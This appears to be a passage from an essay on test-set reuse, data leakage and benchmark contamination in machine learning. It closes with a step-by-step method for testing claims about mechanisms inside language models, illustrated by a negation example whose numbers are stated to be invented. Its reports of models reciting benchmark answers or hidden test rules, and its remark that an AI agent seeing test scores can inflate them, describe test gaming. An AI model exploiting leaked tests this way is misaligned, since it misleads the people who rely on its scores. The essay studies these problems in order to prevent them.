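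This experiment could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's old score by the same amount. Testing for this requires a second sample from exactly the same source, which Kaggle's private test sets usually provide. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, most with thousands of submissions, and found little or no sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

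Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a split that was not random. One had only 209 public and 209 private examples, so the margin of error on one score alone was 9.4 points. Another divided its brain recordings by person. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents public scores as less reliable, but it highlights the competitions with the largest gaps.

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for the absence of harm. One is that researchers behave rather like the Ladder, because they mostly publish and build on models that beat the record, so the other scores have little influence. The other is that the models resemble each other. Researchers train them on the same data with similar methods, and on CIFAR-10 the networks shared many errors. A thousand networks that fail on the same images give far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand independent ones. The experiments do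 not show which explanation is right.

I doubt that either gives much protection to claims about what a trained network computes. Thousands of internal units can differ from each other far more than two image networks do, discovery sets may contain only a few hundred inputs, and no public record determines which explanations survive. The reassuring evidence about benchmarks also concerns the ranking of models more than their scores. The ImageNet scores fell by more than ten points although the ranking held, and "this circuit reproduces 90% of the behaviour" is a claim about a score.

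Automated research increases the number of candidates. When Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model revise hundreds of programs to explain a simulated fish brain, they used only validation errors in the search and kept the test recordings out of it. An AI agent that can see test scores as it works lacks this protection. If it tries a million variants on 1,000 examples, the margin of error is 9.4 points even if it never uses one score to design the next variant. Such agents are built to use scores this way, so the error can be larger.

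### Leakage in published research

Reuse at least leaves the test examples out of training, which many published studies have failed to do. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers in all. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These papers are not a random sample, so the totals don't show how common leakage is, but one review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

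Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The table gives an example of each and a similar mistake someone could make when testing a mechanism claim.

| Type of leakage | Example | Similar mistake with a mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its training data | Scoring an explanation on its discovery set |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling gaps in the test data with estimates based on both sets | Simplifying a network's activity with directions found on all the prompts |
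| Choosing features on all the data | Picking the best predictors of a disease before splitting the patients | Picking a unit or circuit before splitting the prompts |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets | Prompts that differ only in punctuation |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it | Letting a probe read activity from after the network has given its answer |
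| Data from the future | Forecasting events with a model trained on later ones | Predicting a training run with constants fitted to its later steps |
| Related examples in both sets | Different images of the same patient | Prompts from the same template |
| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Leaving out prompts that the network gets wrong |

Some of these are not mistakes if the claim is narrow enough, such as an explanation meant to cover only one template.

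Research on predicting civil wars shows how much a leak can matter. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers in this field that used separate training and test data and shared their complete code and data. Four reported that complex methods, such as random forests, did much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in only those four.

One of the four papers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Records of countries have many gaps, and software can estimate a missing value from the rest of the table. If the table includes the test rows and their outcomes, the estimates can carry information about which countries went to war. Two other papers incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did no better than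 logistic regression in three papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

Such a leak can also mislead people about causes. Breiman trusted a random forest to show which measurements mattered for hepatitis patients because it predicted better than logistic regression. Someone who applied the same reasoning to the uncorrected civil-war results would have trusted the forest over logistic regression to show what leads to war, even though it did not actually predict better.

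Readers can rarely spot leakage from a paper alone. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the errors in the civil-war studies without the code and data. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage.

### How test questions reach training data

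Contamination is leakage in which test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with large language models because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and people post test questions and answers in public code, papers and discussions. Developers often delete training passages that share long runs of words with a known test, but this misses paraphrases.

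Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. A low loss on the test questions is one sign, but text can be easy to predict for other reasons. Another common check is to give the model the beginning of a question and ask for the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) is about the false positives and false negatives of such tests. If only a few words are missing, for example, a model may guess them without having seen the question. A third method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores lower on them.

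In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used the third method on GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. They checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

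Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that gave the original test questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had memorised some of those questions. The margin of error for a single score on 1,205 problems is 3.9 points, so a small drop in one model could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a consistent drop across a family.

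The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and its developer is unlikely to have removed test questions for that model alone. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems, so memorising part of a test doesn't imply that a model has learned nothing else. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

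### What happened to benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, the strongest models also showed signs of contamination. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python programs. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

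OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description, though OpenAI gave examples rather than a count. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 exactly quoted a programmer's comment from the code. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence because the model received a hint that revealed most of the fix.

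Memory helped with these tasks because many of them were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Some hidden tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2, while working on that task, mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the program had introduced it. A better programmer who had never seen the program's release notes would probably have failed the task.

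OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every public ranking come with an audit trail, including checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

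The most direct evidence of contamination comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examines four base models (language models before the further training that turns them into assistants). Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved questions followed by a new one, and stop it after its answer. This paper instead let the models keep writing and compared the output with the rest of the test set. It counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer, when neither was in the input. The table gives the percentage of each test set that leaked.

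| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |

Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced programming problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example". Such long exact matches are unlikely to be guesses.

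Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, and moved it from first place among the four models to last. The 68.6 is a lower limit, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. The published figures imply that it got about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not recite, compared with 91% overall. On OpenBookQA the figures are 97% and 99%. Either ERNIE can solve such questions or it had also trained on the ones it didn't recite, and testing it on newly written questions could show which.

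*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs of contamination in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On nine of 63 computer tasks, the model stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. A model might guess some of these rules. But in an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 kept following such a rule even after experimenters changed the instructions to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a sensible guess. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on 89 modified versions of familiar programming tasks than on the originals, though the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

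Evidence about leading closed models, whose weights are not public, is less clear. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess missing parts of questions. The models succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated problems, as would be expected if they had seen some of the existing questions. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of Korean exam questions and found no strong evidence of memorisation. However, the models usually did not try to continue the questions faithfully, so the test could easily have missed memorisation. The models in both studies already have successors, to which the results may not apply.

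### Private and newly written questions

Keeping the test questions private makes contamination less likely, but doesn't prevent reuse. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract puzzles, have acknowledged this risk. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles by 2024. With 100 puzzles, the margin of error is 14 points for one system and 25 points for 10,000 systems designed without seeing any scores. The inflation was probably smaller if many entries were similar, but nobody can check this using only those 100 puzzles.

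Private questions can also leak during testing, because researchers have to send them to the developer's computers to test a closed model. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but kept some problems in reserve in case they did.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish between the best models. Expert-curated benchmarks lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. This is not evidence that contamination is harmless, since models can also saturate a benchmark by getting better at the task.

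Another approach is to use questions written after developers collected the model's training data. These can't have leaked into that training, provided that the cut-off date is right and the questions are not variations on older ones. This no longer holds for later models trained on the questions. Older models can also help show whether new questions are harder than old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, whose training data are older than GSM8K, and found that they did about equally well on the old and new problems. The new problems were therefore probably not harder, so the drops in later models' scores needed another explanation.

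Contamination can make a claim about a mechanism false even when the benchmark score is roughly right. Suppose ERNIE has memorised the answers to most GSM8K questions. A researcher who wants to know how it solves arithmetic problems finds a circuit using half of the questions and tests it on the other half. The circuit may do well because it recalls memorised answers. Newly written problems could show whether it also does arithmetic, but the second half can't, because it wasn't held out from ERNIE's training.

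Leaked questions also make claims about learning harder to test. If extra training raises a model's score on them, the training may have improved its reasoning or only its recall of the answers. Standard prompts in interpretability research can leak too. Many papers include the sentence in which John gives something to Mary, along with its answer, and a language model trained on those papers may complete it partly from memory.

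## How to test a claimed mechanism on held-out data

Many of the failures described so far happened because researchers decided how to test a claim after seeing the data that should have tested it. The steps below give an order for making those decisions. They apply to claims about learning as well as to explanations of trained networks. The running example is an explanation, and both it and its numbers are invented. A researcher thinks that one direction in a language model's activations (a weighted sum of many units) encodes negation, and that the model uses it to distinguish "The cat is in the kitchen" from "The cat is not in the kitchen".

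### 1. Write down the claim

The researcher should write down the claim, what it predicts and what result would refute it. "This direction encodes negation" is too vague to refute. A testable version might be: "In one layer, for at least 90% of short English sentences, activity along this direction is above a fixed threshold if the sentence is negated and below it if not, whatever words express the negation. If we remove the direction, the model will answer questions about negated sentences as if they were not negated." Accuracy clearly below 90% would refute the first prediction, and unchanged answers would refute the second.

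*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) asks interpretability researchers to make similar predictions about when the model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that. Government bodies give related advice about testing what models can do. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. It also calls preregistration best practice, and its version includes drafting the results report before testing the model.

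The plan should also specify the method of measurement. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

### 2. Choose what to hold out

The unit to hold out depends on how far the claim is meant to reach.

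| The claim should hold for | Hold out whole |
|---|---|
| New sentences of a form already studied | Examples |
| Other ways of phrasing the task | Templates |
| New writers, speakers or patients | People |
| Text from other websites or software projects | Sources |
| Future data | Periods, keeping the latest for the test |
| Data that someone else collected | Datasets |
| Networks that differ only in their random choices | Seeds |
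| Networks with other designs or training settings | Training runs |

The negation claim covers any wording, so the researcher needs to hold out templates, including some that use words such as "never" and "nobody".

Researchers can easily split a dataset by too small a unit when it contains many variants of each item. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used 250 templates for arithmetic problems, which other researchers had derived from 100 original questions at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first divided the templates at each level into a pilot set and a held-out set, so most of the original questions behind the pilot set also appeared in the held-out set at another level. Dividing by original question instead left the main result unchanged, but one method of correcting error bars looked worse. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 76% of the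 time, down from 80%. Part of that drop may have come from the new pilot set having fewer distinct questions.

### 3. Split the data before exploring

Researchers need to split the data into discovery, validation and test sets before making the first plot, because they can't undo having seen an example.

The first step is to keep near-duplicates from being split between the held-out data and the rest. A simple way is to ignore capitals and punctuation, look for long runs of shared words, and either delete the extra copies or put all the copies in the same set. A researcher who does this after seeing results may be tempted to count a sentence as a duplicate only when the explanation fails on it.

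The International Network suggests using two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Highleyman's rule from 1962 would give the test set at least half. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers usually matter more. With 500 items, a 20% share leaves 100 for the test, and a score of 90% on 100 items is compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 94%. Sentences are usually easy to write, so an interpretability researcher can work out how many test items the claim needs and then collect them.

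### 4. Make every choice on validation data

The researcher has to choose a layer, a threshold, a method for finding the direction, and a rule for excluding odd sentences. Making each choice on a set of data favours whatever happens to work on that data. In the example, the researcher uses the discovery set to find a direction in each of the model's 24 layers, then keeps the direction with the best validation score.

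Nothing should change after that. *Molecular signatures from omics data*, which discusses medical tests based on thousands of biological measurements, says that researchers must have "locked down" the exact computation by the end of this stage. For the negation claim, this means saving the layer, the threshold, the scoring code and the numbers that define the direction.

### Cross-validation for small datasets

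With only 200 examples, three separate sets may all be too small. The researcher can instead use k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts, called folds. With five folds, the researcher finds a direction using four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set. The result is the average of the five scores. Each fold should consist of whole held-out units, so 20 templates would give four per fold.

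The entire search has to start again in each round of cross-validation. A common mistake is to select features using all the data and cross-validate only the later steps. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation of this mistake. Each dataset had 20 simulated patients with 6,000 random gene measurements, and the experimenters arbitrarily put ten patients in each of two classes, so no program could do better than guess on new patients.

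| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Select genes, fit and score on all 20 patients | No errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Select genes on all 20, then cross-validate | No errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Select genes again in each round of cross-validation | Median of 11 errors out of 20 |

Another mistake is to use the same cross-validation score to choose a setting and to report how well it works. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) tuned two kinds of classifier on random datasets of 40 samples. The true error was 50%, but the best cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one kind and 38% for the other.

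Nested cross-validation avoids this. The researcher sets each outer fold aside in turn for scoring and makes all the choices by an inner cross-validation on the rest. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone described this procedure in 1974, though researchers now usually leave out whole folds instead of single cases. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 24 layers, the researcher has to find a direction 5 × (4 × 24 + 1) = 485 times.

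As Simon explains, a cross-validation score evaluates the method of building a model, not any one model. This is a drawback for mechanism claims because five rounds produce five directions, possibly in different layers, while the claim is about one. The researcher should therefore check how similar the five directions are. If they differ a lot, a good average score shows that the method reliably finds something predictive, but it doesn't support any single direction.

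The usual error bars for cross-validation are also too narrow, because the rounds share most of their training data, which makes their errors correlated. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, found cases where the intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as they should. Their correction is also called nested cross-validation, but its purpose is to make the intervals accurate.

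### 5. Set baselines

To interpret a score, a researcher has to know what a false claim would score on the same test. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places checked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT network whose weights are random. A probe trained on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could partly predict whether held-out sentences were positive. Even with random weights, different words produce different activations, and a probe can learn from those differences.

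These four baselines test for different problems:

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What it means if the baseline does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Repeats the search with the discovery labels in random order | Something is wrong with the split or the scoring |
| Random directions | Draws many random directions and keeps the best | Any large search would have succeeded |
| Untrained network | Repeats the search on a copy with random weights | The words alone give away the answer |
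| Nearest neighbour | Gives each new sentence the label of the most similar discovery sentence | The new sentences are too much like the old ones |

Each baseline should get as much searching and tuning as the claimed mechanism did. Control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, are a further check on probes.

A test must also be able to detect a real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that included "positive controls", cases with a known effect. An interpretability researcher could use a network with a hand-built negation mechanism as a positive control. If the test misses that mechanism, its failure to find one in another network is only weak evidence that none exists there.

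### 6. Score the test set once, with an interval

If the claim fails, the researcher should report the failure and test any revised version on new data. An outside organisation can also hold the test data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST, the US standards agency, now runs a programme that scores models on unseen data.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured share and the true one. For a share p measured on n independent examples, it is approximately

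SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90% accuracy on 1,000 sentences, the standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.9 points, in each direction. Hoeffding's inequality gave 4.3 points for the same number of examples because it holds for every possible true accuracy and uses no approximation.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Sentences from one template usually succeed or fail together, so a tenth sentence from the same template tells the researcher little that the first nine did not. For groups of m examples, the variance of the score is multiplied by the design effect,

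1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The standard error is multiplied by its square root. In Qiu's arithmetic problems, ρ was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

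Writing more problems for the same templates hardly helps when ρ is high. With a ρ of 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. The effect of grouping varies between datasets, though. When Qiu grouped programming tasks by software project, ρ was only about 0.04.

Labels can also introduce error. If a language model decides which sentences count as negated, its answers may depend on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors ignoring such variation were 53–70% too small in two applications.

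To compare two explanations, the researcher has to decide beforehand what difference the test should be able to detect. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For two independent samples, 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of examples needed in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this formula, telling 90% from 92% requires 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736)/0.0004, or about 3,200 each. With 1,000 each, the test would miss the difference about two times in three. The software package *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation.

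Scoring both explanations on the same sentences usually takes fewer sentences than scoring them on separate sets, because they tend to fail on the same ones. If the better explanation alone is right on 4% of sentences and the worse one alone on 2%, the researcher needs about 1,170 sentences in total to detect the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. It also suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests of language models, based on detecting a difference of three points.

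### 7. Change the inputs and intervene

The researcher should next test the claim on kinds of input that differ from the discovery set, including some on which it predicts failure. For the negation claim, these might be longer sentences, or sentences from novels and news reports instead of templates.

High accuracy on all of these inputs doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that language models encode grammatical properties their task does not require. The researcher should also remove the direction on fresh sentences and check whether the model's answers change. Removing a random direction of the same strength is a useful comparison, since any large disturbance may change some answers. An intervention that changes the answers can still mislead if it works through a path the network does not normally use.

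### 8. Report the scores side by side

The report should give the discovery score next to the held-out scores and the baselines, so readers can see how far the score falls. It should also state how many candidates the researcher tried, which inputs were left out, and where the claim failed. Lan and colleagues suggest testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting negative cases, to guard against hand-picked examples.

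### The negation example in numbers

The researcher's 200 discovery sentences come from 20 templates, which all use "not" for negation. The validation sentences come from ten further templates of the same kind. The test has two parts. One consists of 1,000 new sentences from the original 20 templates. The other consists of 1,000 sentences from 100 templates that a colleague wrote without seeing the first ones. Half of the colleague's templates use "not", and half use words such as "never", "nobody" and "without". Every template produces equal numbers of negated and ordinary sentences, so guessing gives 50%. These are the invented results, in per cent:

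| Method | Discovery sentences | New sentences, same templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed direction | 98 | 94 | 71 |
| Shuffled labels (average) | 88 | 50 | 50 |
| Best random direction | 71 | 64 | 54 |
| Untrained network | 97 | 91 | 62 |
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | 93 | 58 |

The 98% fit is almost no evidence for the claim, because directions found with shuffled labels also fit 88% of the labels used to find them.

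The direction works on new sentences from these 20 templates, scoring 94%. The standard error is 0.75 points, so the 95% interval runs from 92.5% to 95.5%. This interval applies only to these templates, however many sentences the researcher generates from them. The nearest-neighbour program scores 93% and the untrained network 91%, so this part of the test provides little evidence about what the model has learned.

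The result of 71% refutes the prediction of at least 90%, even after allowing for similarity between sentences from the same template. Each new template contributes ten sentences, and the researcher estimates the correlation between sentences from the same template (ρ) at 0.3, which gives a design effect of 3.7. This raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 76%. If the 1,000 sentences had come from only ten templates, the design effect would have been 30.7, and the interval would have extended nearly 16 points either side of 71%.

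The direction still beats the untrained network by nine points. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both methods do poorly on some of the same templates. Miller's formula for paired scores then gives an interval of about 3 to 15 points for the difference. The trained model therefore seems to have learned something that carries over to new templates.

The researcher had planned to score the two kinds of new template separately. Accuracy is 91% on those with "not" and 51% on the others. The direction appears to detect the word "not" and miss other forms of negation. The original templates could not have shown this, because none of them used another negating word. If the researcher had noticed the pattern only while reading the errors, it would have been a new hypothesis that needed testing on new templates.

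Removing the direction changes the model's answers to questions about 60% of the sentences with "not", but only 4% of those with other negations. Removing a random direction changes the answers for 3% of the sentences in each group. These results support the narrower claim that the model relies on this direction to process "not". A further test could use sentences in which "not" doesn't negate the statement, such as "The cat not only slept but snored".

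### Where the guidance disagrees

Statisticians disagree about how to calculate intervals for small tests. Miller recommends the standard error given above, with an adjustment for groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that this relies on an approximation that fails below a few hundred examples. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. After 20 right answers out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean complete certainty. They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 84% to 100%. I would use the Wilson interval for small, ungrouped tests, since it takes no more work.

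Reliable intervals are harder to get from grouped data. Miller's adjustment estimates the differences between groups from the test itself, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave poor intervals in small samples. Qiu tried a similar approach, resampling whole templates, but with ten templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from other data and using it to widen the ordinary interval raised this to 93%. This method requires suitable earlier results, which a researcher with a new kind of claim may not have.

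The interval can cover either accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark or accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction made in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Mechanism claims are nearly always about the wider population. The interval for that population is larger, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the population.

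Interpretability researchers agree less on what a good test must include. Lan and colleagues recommend checks including random networks and scrambled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting the artefacts such checks expose "a low bar" and says researchers should also test an explanation against specific rival explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none meets all three standards.

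Official guidance mostly covers testing what models can do, and much of it is new. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 to invite comments on a first draft of its guidelines. The International Network's document builds on that draft and covers only automated tests, mainly of models' capabilities.

Some researchers also distrust fixed procedures. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines but warn against treating them as proof of quality. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* says that its principles have no set order and are not a "static checklist", because a result may show that the researcher was studying the wrong kind of object, such as a single unit instead of a pattern across many. That possibility is a good reason to leave exploration free, but it doesn't weaken the case for fixing the claim and the scoring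 before the final test. If that test shows that the claim was about the wrong object, the researcher can go back to exploring but will then need another test set.
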